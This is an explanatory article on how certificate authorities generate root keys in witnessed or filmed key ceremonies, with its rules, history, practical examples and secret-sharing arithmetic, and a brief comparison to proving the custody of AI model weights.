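# Auditor-witnessed root key generation, and whether the same could be done for AI model weights

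## Root keys and the rule that their creation be witnessed

Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that sign the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Each CA depends on a few secret numbers called root keys, and anyone who has a copy of one can sign as that CA. The industry's rules therefore require a CA to create each root key in a scripted procedure called a key ceremony. Either an independent auditor must watch the ceremony in person or the CA must film all of it, and in both cases the auditor must then issue a report on it. The rule is in section 6.1.1.1 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook for publicly trusted website certificates. The Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and companies whose software relies on certificates, mostly browser makers.

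### Why a later inspection comes too late

A key pair consists of two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs documents with it. Anyone who has the public key can check that a signature came from the matching private key, but cannot feasibly compute the private key from it. To sign, the holder's device reduces the document to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key. If somebody later changes one character of the document, the check fails.

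A certificate is a document, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties a public key to an identity such as a bank's domain name. A browser checks the signature with the CA's public key, and it relies on another certificate, one level up, to confirm that this key belongs to the CA. The certificate at the top is the root certificate. The CA signs it with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate, so the signature proves nothing about who the CA is. The browser accepts the root certificate only because the browser's maker has put it on a built-in list called the root store. Companies that keep such lists are called root store operators, and the best known are Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

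In practice the chain has at least three links. The CA uses its root key to sign a certificate for a subordinate CA, which uses its own key to sign the certificates of websites. A CA is not allowed to sign website certificates with its root key. It may use that key only to sign the root's own certificate, the certificates of subordinate CAs, and a few others for internal infrastructure and for the service that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid. The CA therefore needs the root key only occasionally and can keep it offline the rest of the time.

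Root certificates also last much longer than website certificates. A website certificate issued in December 2026 may last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029. A root certificate must last at least about eight years and may last up to about 25. If something goes wrong when a CA creates its root key, the damage can last for decades.

A private key is easy to copy. On the P-384 curve, one of three elliptic curves that the Requirements allow, it is a 48-byte number, short enough to write on an index card. Signatures made with a copy pass the same checks as signatures made with the original, and copying does not change the original.

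Suppose an auditor visits a CA five years after it made a key. She finds the key in its device, the device in a safe, the safe in a guarded room, and the logs in order. She now knows where one copy is, but no test she could run on the key would show that it is the only one. The Forum's *Definitions* count a private key as compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or has had access to it. An inspection shows only the key's present state, so it can't establish that this has never happened.

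The way around this is to start checking before the key exists, when nobody has a copy. If a reliable observer watches the key being generated and sees where each copy goes, the statement "these are all the copies" is true at the end of that day. It stays true as long as reliable records cover everything that happens to those copies afterward. The argument has the form of a proof by induction, with the ceremony as the base case. Without the ceremony, even years of careful records show only that the CA looked after the copies it knew about.

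### Devices and quorums

A hardware security module (HSM) makes key generation something an observer can witness. This tamper-resistant device generates keys inside itself and uses them there. A computer sends the HSM a certificate to sign and gets back a signature, but the private key does not leave the device in readable form. Without an HSM, the key would pass through the memory of an ordinary computer, and the observer would have to vouch for everything running on it.

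An HSM reduces the copying problem but doesn't remove it, because CAs need backups. A CA that lost its root key when a device failed would lose much of its business, and the Requirements' disaster recovery rules require the CA to keep critical cryptographic material at an alternate location. HSMs made for this purpose can therefore export a key in encrypted form, so that the CA can restore it in another HSM. Wherever a private key is outside such a device, the CA must protect it with physical security, encryption or both, and the encryption must be strong enough to resist attack for as long as the key matters. A CA can therefore honestly claim that it knows of every copy of its root key and that no single person can use any of them, but rarely that only one copy exists.

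A quorum is the minimum number of custodians, *m* out of *n*, who must act together to use or restore a key. One well-known way to set up a quorum is Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret number *s* among five custodians so that any three can recover it, a dealer picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and forms the polynomial *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Each custodian receives one of the values *f(1)* to *f(5)*, usually on a smart card. Any three of these values determine the polynomial and therefore *s*, which is *f(0)*. With only two values, every possible *s* remains exactly as likely as before. For a quorum of *m*, the polynomial has degree *m* − 1.

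A three-out-of-five quorum can lose two cards without losing the key, and two dishonest custodians learn nothing about it. But three dishonest custodians can use the key however they like. All five usually work for the CA or under contract to it, so an outsider has no particular reason to rule out collusion. This is the main reason the rules involve an auditor from another organisation.

### The same problem with model weights

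AI developers have a similar secret in their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A training run is the long computation that produces the weights. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, often with the optimiser's state (the training algorithm's working figures). Copying weights, like copying a key, leaves no mark on the original.

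A company that states in 2028 that nobody else holds the weights it trained in 2026 is in the same position as the CA with the five-year-old key. It can show where its own copies are. Could a witnessed record made at the end of the training run help support the claim that nobody else has one? The comparison depends largely on exactly what the certificate rule requires, much of which is in the small print.

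### Section 6.1.1.1, clause by clause

The duties depend on the key's purpose and on who runs the CA that will use it. In the Requirements, as is usual in technical standards, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" marks a recommendation that a CA may depart from after weighing its reasons.

| Key | Key generation script | Auditor as witness, or video of the whole process | Auditor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
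| Root key | Required | Required | Required |
| Key of a subordinate CA that an unaffiliated organisation runs | Required | Required | Required |
| Key of a subordinate CA that the root's operator or its affiliate runs | Recommended | Recommended | Not mentioned |

The Requirements give no reason for the lighter treatment of a CA's own subordinates. A plausible reason is that a CA can revoke a bad subordinate certificate, but no higher CA can revoke a root, so removing one means changing the software on users' machines. An unaffiliated subordinate differs because the root's operator is vouching for a company it does not control.

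Two entities are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same entity controls both. Control can mean either the power to direct management or a share of the votes that local law treats as control, provided the share is at least 10%. Under some countries' company law, a fairly modest stake could therefore make witnessing the creation of a subordinate's key recommended rather than required.

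On a plain reading, whether the condition for root keys applies depends on how the CA uses the key. A CA that made a key for internal use without a witness could not later promote it to a root and argue that the rule had not applied when it made the key. However, the Requirements cover only events on or after 1 July 2012 unless a section states otherwise, so the rule does not cover a root key created in 2010.

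The CA must prepare and follow a key generation script, which the Forum defines as a documented plan of procedures for generating a CA key pair. The script gives an outsider specific steps to check, rather than only the CA's assurance that it was careful. However, Section 6.1.1.1 contains no minimum list of steps, so a CA that exactly follows a thin script has met this clause.

Either a Qualified Auditor must witness the generation of the key pair, or there must be a video of the entire process. The more natural reading of the clause, and the one that CAs and browser makers have worked with, is that the CA does the filming, though grammatically it could be the auditor. A CA that films the process doesn't need to have an outsider in the room.

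A live witness and a video have different strengths, though the clause treats them as equivalent. A person in the room can ask to see the serial number on the back of the HSM, or stop the proceedings if a custodian walks off with a laptop. Someone watching a video later can do neither. But a second auditor, even a hostile one, can watch the video ten years later, when the witness will have forgotten the details and only the report will remain. A CA that wants the benefits of both has to do more than the rule requires.

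A Qualified Auditor must issue a report giving the opinion that the CA followed its ceremony while generating the key and the certificate. The report must also address the controls used to keep the key pair intact and confidential, but it is unclear how, because the wording is ungrammatical. The auditor must give an opinion "that the CA followed its key ceremony" and "the controls used". Presumably the drafters meant an opinion that the controls were adequate, or perhaps that the CA applied them. The requirement about the ceremony is clearer, and obtaining a report is not enough to meet it, since a report concluding that the CA departed from its script does not satisfy the clause. The clause sets no deadline for the report and does not itself require the CA to publish it.

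Whatever the key is for, and so also for a CA's own subordinate keys, the CA has five further duties:

- It must generate the key pair in a physically secured environment.
- It must use staff in trusted roles, under multiple-person control and split knowledge, so that no one person can act alone or knows enough to reconstruct the secret.
- It must generate the key pair inside cryptographic modules that meet the technical and business requirements it has disclosed.
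- It must log what it does.
- It must maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that it generated and protected the private key in line with its own documented procedures, including the script if there is one.

The room, the module and the controls must meet the standards in the CA's own Certificate Policy, which sets out what its certificates can be used for, and its Certification Practice Statement, which describes how it operates. On these points, the CA therefore sets the standards it has to meet. The number of custodians is also left open. Section 6.1.1.1 requires more than one person but does not specify how many, and section 6.2.2, headed "Private key (n out of m) multi-person control", contains no text.

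Section 6.2.7 sets the minimum standard for hardware. The CA must protect its private key in a system or device validated to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-2 or FIPS 140-3, the United States government's standards for cryptographic modules. It may instead use one validated to a suitable profile under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, at assurance level EAL 4 or higher. Validation covers a product's design, so the people at the ceremony have to check for themselves that their device is a genuine and unaltered example of it. Section 6.1.5 adds minimum key sizes, such as 2,048 bits for RSA keys. The list of known weak keys in section 6.1.1.3 applies to customers' keys, not the CA's own.

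The Requirements bind CAs only when makers of browsers and operating systems adopt and enforce them. A CA that ignored section 6.1.1.1 would risk losing its place in root stores, which would nearly end the business of a CA that sells website certificates. Root store operators can also require more than the Forum does, as Mozilla does in its 2026 policy. The CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group*, which maintains the Requirements, lists more than fifty CAs and ten software makers as members, so CAs help write the rule about the ceremonies they must hold.

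The wording above comes from version 2.2.8, which took effect on 16 June 2026. The newest version, released on 2 December 2026, follows ballot SC105, "Remove High Risk language". The CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Ballot* lists the voting results under 28 October. That language covers certificate requests that CAs flag for extra scrutiny, for instance because the domain name looks like a phishing attempt. In the Forum's list of ballots, the others passed since version 2.2.8 have titles about domain names, company registration numbers and the contents of certificates, and none of the titles mentions the generation of CA keys.

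### Who counts as a Qualified Auditor

The CA/Browser Forum defines the Qualified Auditor, on whom the witnessing rule depends, in section 8.2 of *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). The auditor can be an individual, a firm, or a group of either that meets the qualifications collectively. It must be independent of the CA and able to carry out an audit under one of the accepted schemes. It must employ people who are proficient in public key infrastructure, in information security, in auditing both, and in attestation, the accounting practice of giving a formal opinion on another party's statements. It must be bound by law, government regulation or a professional code of ethics. Unless it is a government's internal audit agency, it must also carry professional liability insurance of at least one million US dollars.

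The remaining condition depends on the audit scheme. The WebTrust programme, which grew out of the North American accounting profession, licenses the auditors who use it. A WebTrust audit of a CA applies general criteria for CAs together with criteria for website certificates and network security. The other main scheme comes from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which sets out its audit criteria in the standard EN 319 411-1. An ETSI auditor needs accreditation under ISO 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products and services, applied as another ETSI standard, EN 319 403, specifies. A government CA may use a different internal scheme if its own policy requires it, provided that the scheme either covers everything in WebTrust or ETSI or has comparable criteria that the public can read.

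This list is demanding about the auditor's competence but has only one line on independence, and section 8.3, "Assessor's relationship to assessed entity", is blank. The CA engages the auditor; under section 6.1.1.1, it shall "have" an auditor witness and report. Most financial auditing has the same well-known weakness, that the party being audited hires the auditor. The auditor stays honest mainly because it could otherwise lose things like its WebTrust licence or accreditation, and because root store operators could stop accepting its reports.

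### How the rule took its present form

The CA/Browser Forum adopted version 1.0 of the Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, and it took effect on 1 July 2012. An earlier draft, 30b of the *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011), did not yet contain the present rule. Its section 16.5 only recommended that the auditor witness the ceremony and that it be filmed. The section required only the auditor's report, so an auditor could have reported on a ceremony that no outsider had seen and nobody had filmed.

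The same draft was more exact about the contents of the report. The auditor had to give an opinion on four matters:

- The CA had documented its procedures for generating and protecting the key in its Certificate Policy and its Certification Practice Statement.
- It had put appropriate detail into the procedures.
- It had maintained effective controls over the generation and protection of the key.
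- It had carried out every step in the script.

The point about controls remains, nearly word for word, as the last of the five duties that apply to every CA key. Section 6.1.1.1 now has no equivalent of the point about appropriate detail, although that is the one that would catch a script with too little detail.

By July 2014 the rule had its present form, which requires a script and either a witness or a video. This was stricter than before, because some direct evidence of the event now had to exist, but it required less than the drafters had recommended in 2011, which was both a witness and a video. In 2014 the rule was section 17.7. Its present number dates from April 2015, when the Forum reorganized the whole document to follow RFC 3647, a standard outline for certificate policies.

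The definition of the auditor also changed. Under the 2011 draft, an auditor outside government had to be an independent accounting firm and a member of a body such as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The CA/Browser Forum passed a ballot on auditor qualifications in May 2012 and another, on ETSI auditors, in October 2014. Section 8.2 no longer requires membership of an accountants' institute. The witnessing rule also covers Extended Validation certificates, which name a legal entity whose identity the CA has checked. The Forum's Extended Validation Guidelines, which are stricter than the Baseline Requirements, have incorporated them by reference since 2012.

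### Can the evidence come afterwards?

In July 2014, members of the Forum's public mailing list argued over whether an auditor who had not been present when a root key was created could write the report afterwards. In the case they discussed, the CA had followed a proper script and filmed the process, but no auditor had issued the report. The drafters had apparently not thought this case through.

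Gervase Markham of Mozilla wrote that the auditor must be able to say that the CA followed its ceremony, and also to say something about the controls that protected the key. He saw no problem if the script and the film were enough for both.

The technical manager of tScheme, a British body that approves trust services, doubted that a script and a video would suffice. He thought a video could perhaps confirm a condition such as "only three people in the room", but that the two were unlikely to show how a CA secures its processes. Markham asked for an example of something that section 17.7 required auditors to check and that the script and video would not cover.

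Barreira (2014) replied twenty minutes later, in *BRs, audits and historical point-in-time events*, describing what had happened at Izenpe, the Spanish CA whose technical side he ran. The root key already existed when auditors first examined Izenpe under the ETSI scheme. The auditor compared the written procedure with the video of the ceremony, in which a ceremony master announced each step, who was taking part and what they had to do. The auditor found this easy to follow, and Barreira saw no major issue.

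This is fairly convincing evidence on the first of Markham's questions. A film can show whether people followed a script, particularly if someone reads the steps aloud. On the controls, the tScheme manager seems to have had the stronger argument. A camera does not record whether somebody tampered with the HSM before it came out of its box, or where the backup cards went that evening, but an auditor in the room would not see these things either. Whether the ceremony is watched live or recorded, it has to be supported by other evidence, such as purchase records, seals on the equipment and the log of the safe. The advantage of a live witness is that they can intervene, for example by asking for the seal number and refusing to go on until somebody has read it out.

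The current text largely settles the narrow question in Barreira's favour. A CA may film instead of inviting a witness, but an auditor must report in either case. An absent auditor must therefore be able to report from the film, or the option to film would be useless. Section 6.1.1.1 also sets no deadline for the report, so it does not rule out one written a year later.

A long gap does weaken the evidence, though. The CA has held the film all that time, and the auditor needs some reason to believe it is complete and unedited. In 2014 it was reasonable to assume that nobody would forge several hours of footage of a machine room, but that assumption is less safe now. A CA could largely address this concern by publishing a hash of the recording on the day of the ceremony, so that any later change could be detected, but section 6.1.1.1 does not require it to.

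A root key made since July 2012 without a witness or a film cannot be repaired this way. Sworn statements from the custodians would be some evidence, but the clause does not provide for them, and the custodians are the people whose conduct is in question. The CA can generate a new key in a proper ceremony, which takes perhaps a day, but the new root can then take years to reach browsers and people's devices.

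## Preparing and running the ceremony

If a CA generates a root key with neither a witness nor a video recording, it cannot correct that afterwards, so it has to settle nearly everything about the ceremony in advance. Section 6.1.1.1 does not specify what the script must contain, but the audit criteria do. For CAs with WebTrust auditors, the relevant criterion is 4.1 in *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019), from CPA Canada, the accountants' organisation that licenses those auditors.

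### What the script must contain

Criterion 4.1 lists eight things that a key generation script includes:

- the roles in the ceremony and each participant's responsibilities
- approval to hold it
- the cryptographic hardware and the activation materials, meaning the cards and codes that unlock it
- the specific steps
- the physical security that the location needs
- procedures for storing the hardware and activation materials securely afterward
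- a sign-off in which participants and witnesses indicate whether the ceremony followed the script
- a note of any deviations from the script

Below the criterion, CPA Canada gives "illustrative controls", examples of how a CA might meet it. These are more exact than the criterion, adding software to the list of equipment, along with identifying details such as serial numbers. They also break the steps down: prepare the hardware, check the operating system and other software against known hashes, install them, generate the key, back it up, sign the certificate, shut down, and prepare everything for storage. A CA can meet the criterion in other ways, but if its script omits one of these items, the auditor will probably ask why.

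The item about deviations is there because something is expected to go wrong. A six-hour ceremony with no recorded deviations may have gone perfectly, or someone may have stopped recording them.

WebTrust's criterion for witnessing calls for an independent party, a video or both, and one of its illustrative controls allows the CA's internal auditors to be the witnesses. The Baseline Requirements are stricter for a root key, so a CA that used only its internal auditors as witnesses and recorded no video would satisfy the illustrative control but violate section 6.1.1.1.

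In practice the script can be a bundle of documents. Starfield Technologies, a subsidiary of GoDaddy, made three root keys in Phoenix over two days in August 2025. According to Starfield Technologies' *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* (2025), it used a main script and eleven separate procedures for jobs such as initialising an HSM or moving files by USB stick. The oldest of these procedures dated from June 2024. It makes sense to reuse procedures that have worked before, but the auditor then has to check that each copy on the table is the version the CA approved. (The auditors of the 2025 ceremonies applied version 2.2.2 of the WebTrust criteria. The wording above is from version 2.2.)

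### Choosing the certificates

Before anyone uses an HSM, the CA has to decide what the new keys will sign. A certificate profile sets out a certificate's contents, such as its name, key type, dates and permitted uses. Nobody can edit a certificate once the CA has signed it, so a mistake in the profile can last as long as the root.

The profiles also have to satisfy the root store operators' own rules, or a correctly run ceremony could produce a root that an operator won't accept. In March 2026 Apple told CAs that it was revising its minimum key sizes for roots and that new roots would have to serve a single purpose, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). Apple also asks CAs to justify having several similar roots.

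Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free website certificates, dealt with this by publishing its plan. On 18 July 2025 Gable (2025), in *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, described the planned certificates on a Mozilla mailing list and asked for comments, down to "the smallest nitpicks". He linked to complete draft certificates. The plan was as follows, with "intermediate" as Let's Encrypt's word for the certificate of a subordinate CA:

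| Planned certificate | Number | Key in the certificate | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root YR | 1 | RSA, 4,096 bits | Itself |
| Root YE | 1 | ECDSA, P-384 curve | Itself |
| Intermediates YR1, YR2 and YR3 | 3 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Root YR |
| Intermediates YE1, YE2 and YE3 | 3 | ECDSA, P-384 curve | Root YE |
| Cross-signatures on the two new roots | 2 | The new roots' keys | Older roots X1 and X2 |
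| Renewed cross-signature on Root X2 | 1 | Root X2's key | Root X1 |

RSA and ECDSA are two kinds of signature. A cross-signature is a second certificate for the new root's key, signed with an older root's key. A phone that doesn't have Root YE on its list of trusted roots can still accept it, because the older root is on the list.

Gable explained most of the choices. Let's Encrypt made two roots at once so that its RSA and ECDSA branches would be the same age. The new cross-signatures would last seven years instead of five so that they wouldn't be close to expiring at the next root ceremony, presumably in 2030. The intermediates would not permit certificates that identify the client in a connection, because some root stores now reject new hierarchies that permit them.

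Sándor Szőke of the Hungarian CA Microsec reviewed the drafts and asked one question, which was whether the new roots needed a field they lacked, called the authority key identifier. One section of the Requirements recommends this field, and another says that its contents "must be present". Gable replied that a CA may leave the field out, and that the second rule applies only if the field is there. Szőke's reading was reasonable, and it was much better to settle the question in July than after the ceremony.

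On Let's Encrypt's own forum, in the thread *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony*, some people asked why it had not chosen P-256, a faster curve that more software can check. The answer was that this would help almost nobody. The new ECDSA root relies on a cross-signature from Root X2, which already uses P-384, so software that can't check P-384 would fail to verify that signature anyway.

The ceremony took place on 3 September 2025, 47 days after the preview, and BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant* (2025) gave a favourable opinion on it. Let's Encrypt then announced the results in *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy*, and anyone can compare them with the drafts. For example, the cross-signature that Let's Encrypt (2025) issued for Root YE runs from 3 September 2025 to 2 September 2032, the promised seven years. Publishing drafts protects against quiet changes on the day as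 well as against mistakes. It doesn't catch everything, and a defect in the output came to light later.

### Rehearsing

A rehearsal should test the certificates and the equipment, and these need different methods.

Software is enough for the certificates. Let's Encrypt's *ceremony*, the program that makes its keys and certificates, reads its instructions from a single configuration file. Reviewers can check that file instead of a long series of typed commands, but they do have to read it. In the program's own manual, the sample file for a root names the certificate "CA intermediate", and the sample file for an intermediate names it "CA root". The swapped names are harmless in a manual, but a machine would sign either certificate without reporting an error.

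Let's Encrypt also publishes near-copies of the files from its past ceremonies, with scripts that anyone can run. The scripts use SoftHSM, a program that imitates the HSM, and each one specifies which version of the ceremony program to use. A rehearsal has to run every earlier ceremony in order, because the cross-signatures need the old roots' private keys and the real keys aren't published. Staff produce the real files by mechanically transforming the public ones. The CA's policy authority and security officers then review, approve and lock the result. Outsiders can't see the locked files, so the auditor has to compare them with the public ones.

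SoftHSM can't show how a real device will behave. On 29 April 2026 two people at the CCAT Observatory created a root for the observatory's private CA, which the Baseline Requirements do not cover. According to CCAT's *Lessons learned* (2026), the command for creating the root certificate took several attempts, partly because the HSM's driver had added a suffix to the name they had given the device, so another program could not find it. The steps also alternated between two HSMs, with seven changeovers, and at each one they could have initialised the wrong device. The revised script has only two changeovers. A full rehearsal on spare HSMs of the same model, with the same laptop and software, would probably have exposed most of these problems.

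### Auditor or film, offline or networked

A CA that can choose between having an auditor attend and filming the ceremony should do both. The auditor charges a fee and travel expenses, and filming costs very little. The auditors of both the Starfield and the Let's Encrypt ceremonies watched in person. A CA that relies on video alone can lose its only evidence to a bad disk. This happened to SecureTrust (2021), which revoked seven subordinate CAs after finding that the video of their key ceremony was unusable. Two cameras that record to separate disks make this much less likely. Somebody should also play back the recordings before people leave, while the CA can still wipe the HSM and start again.

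The HSM can be a device that plugs into one computer or a network appliance. CCAT used USB sticks and a laptop with its network connections off. A stick is cheap and fits in an envelope, but it is also easy to carry off unnoticed. A network appliance can still be isolated from other networks. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, used one to sign domain-name records under DNSSEC. In the March edition of its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the operator connects the HSM to a single laptop with an Ethernet cable and tests the link.

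A real network connection would let staff sign a new list of revoked certificates without gathering in a guarded room. That convenience is decisive for subordinate CAs, which sign website certificates all day, but a root signs so rarely that a connection would save little work while exposing it to attackers for decades. Keyfactor's *Top 5 Root CA Key Signing Ceremony Mistakes* puts connecting an offline root at the top of its list. Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, advises rebuilding the machine if it has been online even briefly to install updates. This seems right, since nobody can later prove that nothing came in while it was connected.

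### The size of the quorum

With a quorum of three out of seven, any of (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 groups of three custodians can use the key. The CA can lose four custodians and still use the key, and two dishonest custodians cannot use it by themselves. In general, a quorum of *m* out of *n* survives *n* − *m* losses and resists *m* − 1 colluders. These two numbers always add up to *n* − 1, which is six here, so for each additional colluder the CA guards against, it can tolerate one fewer loss.

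| Quorum | Smallest groups that can act | Losses it survives | Colluders it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 21 | 2 | 4 |

The number of groups is not a measure of safety, as the equal figures for three and four show.

A high quorum can be a nuisance even if no custodian has died or lost a card. Suppose each of the seven custodians has a one-in-five chance of being unavailable on any given day, independently of the others. The CA will then fall short on about 0.5% of days if it needs three of them, and on about 15% if it needs five. The higher rate is tolerable for a key that signs a few times a year at planned events, but it would be awkward in an emergency.

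CPA Canada's illustrative controls suggest a minimum of more than two custodians for root keys, so at least three. Who the custodians are probably matters more than whether there are three or four. Seven employees who report to the same director are closer to one custodian than to seven, because the director could give them all the same order. For the key that signs the top level of the domain-name system, IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers from separate organisations.

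### Splitting a key and unlocking a device

Secret sharing is easiest to follow with a quorum of two, which needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and so gets the line *f(x)* = 5 + 3*x*. The three custodians receive these shares:

- *f(1)* = 8
- *f(2)* = 11
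- *f(3)* = 14

The secret is *f(0)*, the point where the line starts. Any two custodians can work out the slope and follow the line back to it:

- With 8 and 11, the slope is 11 − 8 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.
- With 11 and 14, the slope is 14 − 11 = 3, and 11 − 2 × 3 = 5.
- With 8 and 14, the slope is (14 − 8) / 2 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.

A custodian who has only the 8 knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. If the secret were 10, for example, the slope would be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. The remainders are essential because, with ordinary arithmetic and a positive slope, the custodian would know that the secret was less than 8.

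The method does not detect incorrect shares. If the first custodian's card is damaged and gives 9 instead of 8, then 9 and 11 produce a secret of 7, with no sign of an error. A CA that splits a secret should therefore test the recovery during the ceremony, while the original still exists.

A CA with a "three of seven" rule may have split the key into seven shares through secret sharing, so that any three custodians can combine theirs to recover the key and use it on any computer. Many HSMs instead keep the key whole inside the device, which signs only after three of the seven cards are presented. If the cards only unlock that device, a thief who steals three of them but not the HSM cannot sign anything.

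The two designs also fail in different ways. Mathematics prevents fewer than three people from rebuilding a split key, but once three people have rebuilt it, any of them might keep a copy. An HSM keeps the key inside the device, but only the device's software enforces the quorum, so a faulty or altered device could sign without the cards. CPA Canada covers the two in separate controls, one for exporting keys in encrypted fragments and one for activating a key with *m* out of *n* people. A CA can use both, for instance by keeping the key in an HSM that requires three cards and splitting the key that encrypts the backup. Someone judging a ceremony can tell which design it uses by asking whether a person with three cards could rebuild the key without the HSM.

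In Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, each of the five keyholders has their own complete key, so no key has to be split or combined. Software accepts the project's root document only if at least three keyholders have signed it. This requires software that can count valid signatures, whereas browsers expect one signature on a certificate.

### Checking the equipment and admitting people

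Under CPA Canada's illustrative controls, the manufacturer sends the HSM by registered post or a similar method in tamper-evident packaging. When it arrives, staff inspect the seal, test the device and check its settings, and at least two trusted employees are present when it is installed. At the ceremony, the witness can see whether the seal is intact and whether the serial number on the case matches the script. The device can also report a serial number and software version, but the witness has to take these on trust because altered software could report false ones.

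Software is easier to check, because anyone can compute the hash of a disc and compare it with a known value. In the January edition of Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the administrator computes the hash of the disc that starts the laptop and reads the hash's 64 digits aloud, four at a time. A witness writes them down, and others can compare them with the hash from the first ceremony, printed in the script's appendix. Computing the hash on a second computer is safer, because a laptop running tampered software could display the expected digits.

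CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook* has the operator check every file on the USB stick against a list of hashes and treats any mismatch as tampering. The list is on the same stick, so someone who replaced a program could also replace its hash, and every line would still come out as "OK". Printing the hash of the list beforehand and having the witness bring the printout would fix this.

In the same playbook, the operator unplugs the Ethernet cable, turns off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in the laptop's firmware, and then runs a command to confirm that no network connection is active. The witness can see the cable and the command's output, but has to assume that the laptop has no hidden radio unless somebody has removed the wireless card.

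These checks should be done in front of the auditor, so in practice people enter the room before most of them happen. At Packet Clearing House, staff test the sound and video first. A witness then checks each person's government photo identification at the door, notes its number and the time of entry, and gives the person an identification vest. Participants may bring their own cameras, so the organiser's recording need not be the only one.

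After that, a fixed routine makes the event easy to follow. In Packet Clearing House's version, the administrator reads each step aloud, performs it and announces the time, and the witness writes down the time and initials the step. All of this is visible to the people in the room, and none of it depends on the HSM. Ceremonies also need rules for breaks, because they can run for hours. One ceremony for the domain-name system's top-level key in May 2022 took fourteen people six hours, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. Keyfactor warns against leaving a new root unattended in a conference room during lunch. Before a break, somebody should lock up the equipment, or the auditor should stay with it.

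### Making the key

Initialising an HSM erases it and sets new codes or cards. The witness can count the cards and see who takes each one. If there are several HSMs, the witness should also check that the operator has the right one. CCAT handled this by plugging in one HSM at a time and having the operator read out its serial number before going on. The witness can't see whether the device erased everything or will require three cards. The operator can easily test the card requirement by trying with two cards, and the device should reject the attempt.

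The operator then generates the key, which at CCAT took a single command ending with the message "Key pair generated". This is the purpose of the ceremony, but it gives the witness less to observe than any other step. The witness can confirm that the operator typed the approved command and that the message appeared, but has to trust the device for nearly everything else: that it chose the key at random, made only one, and will not release it in readable form. Some HSMs can sign a statement that they generated a particular key internally and will not export it, and anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. This is useful evidence, but it depends on trusting the manufacturer, because the witness could not tell if the device's random numbers were predictable to the person who designed it.

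The operator now has the HSM sign the root certificate. The certificate is public, so the witness can now check much more. The witness can use any computer to confirm that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, and can compare each field with the approved profile.

The certificate's fingerprint is a hash of the whole file, usually 64 digits and letters. Someone reads it aloud in groups of four while the witness follows on another screen or on paper. The auditor puts the fingerprint in the report. Anyone who later downloads the certificate can recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the report to confirm that the certificate is the one created at the ceremony.

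CCAT tells its staff not to read the fingerprint aloud. The playbook's reasons are that comparing paper directly with the screen catches errors that listening may miss, and that a rule of silence keeps people from reading out PINs by habit. *Lessons learned* gives a weaker reason, that a phone or smartwatch might pick up the fingerprint and an attacker who knew it early could substitute it. The fingerprint will be public anyway, and knowing it doesn't help anyone make a different certificate with the same fingerprint. For a public root, reading aloud has the advantage of putting the value on the film's soundtrack, where a later auditor can hear it. A CA can compare the fingerprint both by eye and aloud, and keep the PINs silent. It also has to keep the PINs off the film, which takes care because CCAT's commands for initialising the HSM and generating the key show the PIN on the screen as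 it is typed.

### Backups, cards and seals

CPA Canada's illustrative controls allow a CA to export a key for backup in three ways: encrypted under another well-protected key, as encrypted fragments controlled by several people, or inside another secure device. Backups must be at least as well protected as the key in use. The witness can count the backup devices and note their serial numbers, but can't see whether a backup contains the right key or whether the HSM exported another copy. The CA can test a backup by restoring it to a second HSM and using that device to sign one of the planned intermediates. If the signature verifies against the root's public key, the backup works, and the root has signed nothing beyond what was planned. No similar test can rule out another copy, so the witness has to rely on the HSM and on having seen every cable and memory stick that touched it.

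CCAT's playbook has no step for backing up the root key. The key is on one USB stick, and if the stick fails, the observatory has to start over, which is perhaps acceptable for a private CA. The playbook also says to store the stick in the same envelope as the paper with its PINs, so whoever opens the envelope can sign as the root. A public CA could not do this and still claim that no one person can use its key.

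The custodians may have had their cards since the HSM was initialised, but the record should still show which custodian has which card and where each one will keep it after the ceremony. No safe should contain both the HSM and enough cards to use it. The witness sees the cards leave the room but not where they end up, so the CA needs access logs from the safes to document their storage. Auditors' expectations in this area are still changing. WebTrust updated its guidance on dual physical access to key material in March 2026, according to the minutes of the CA/Browser Forum.

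The HSMs, the backups and the start-up disc go into tamper-evident bags with printed numbers. The witness copies the numbers into the record and can watch the bags go into the safe. At the next ceremony, someone checks the numbers against the record before opening anything. A matching number and an intact bag are fairly good evidence that nobody has touched the contents, if the CA controls its supply of empty bags.

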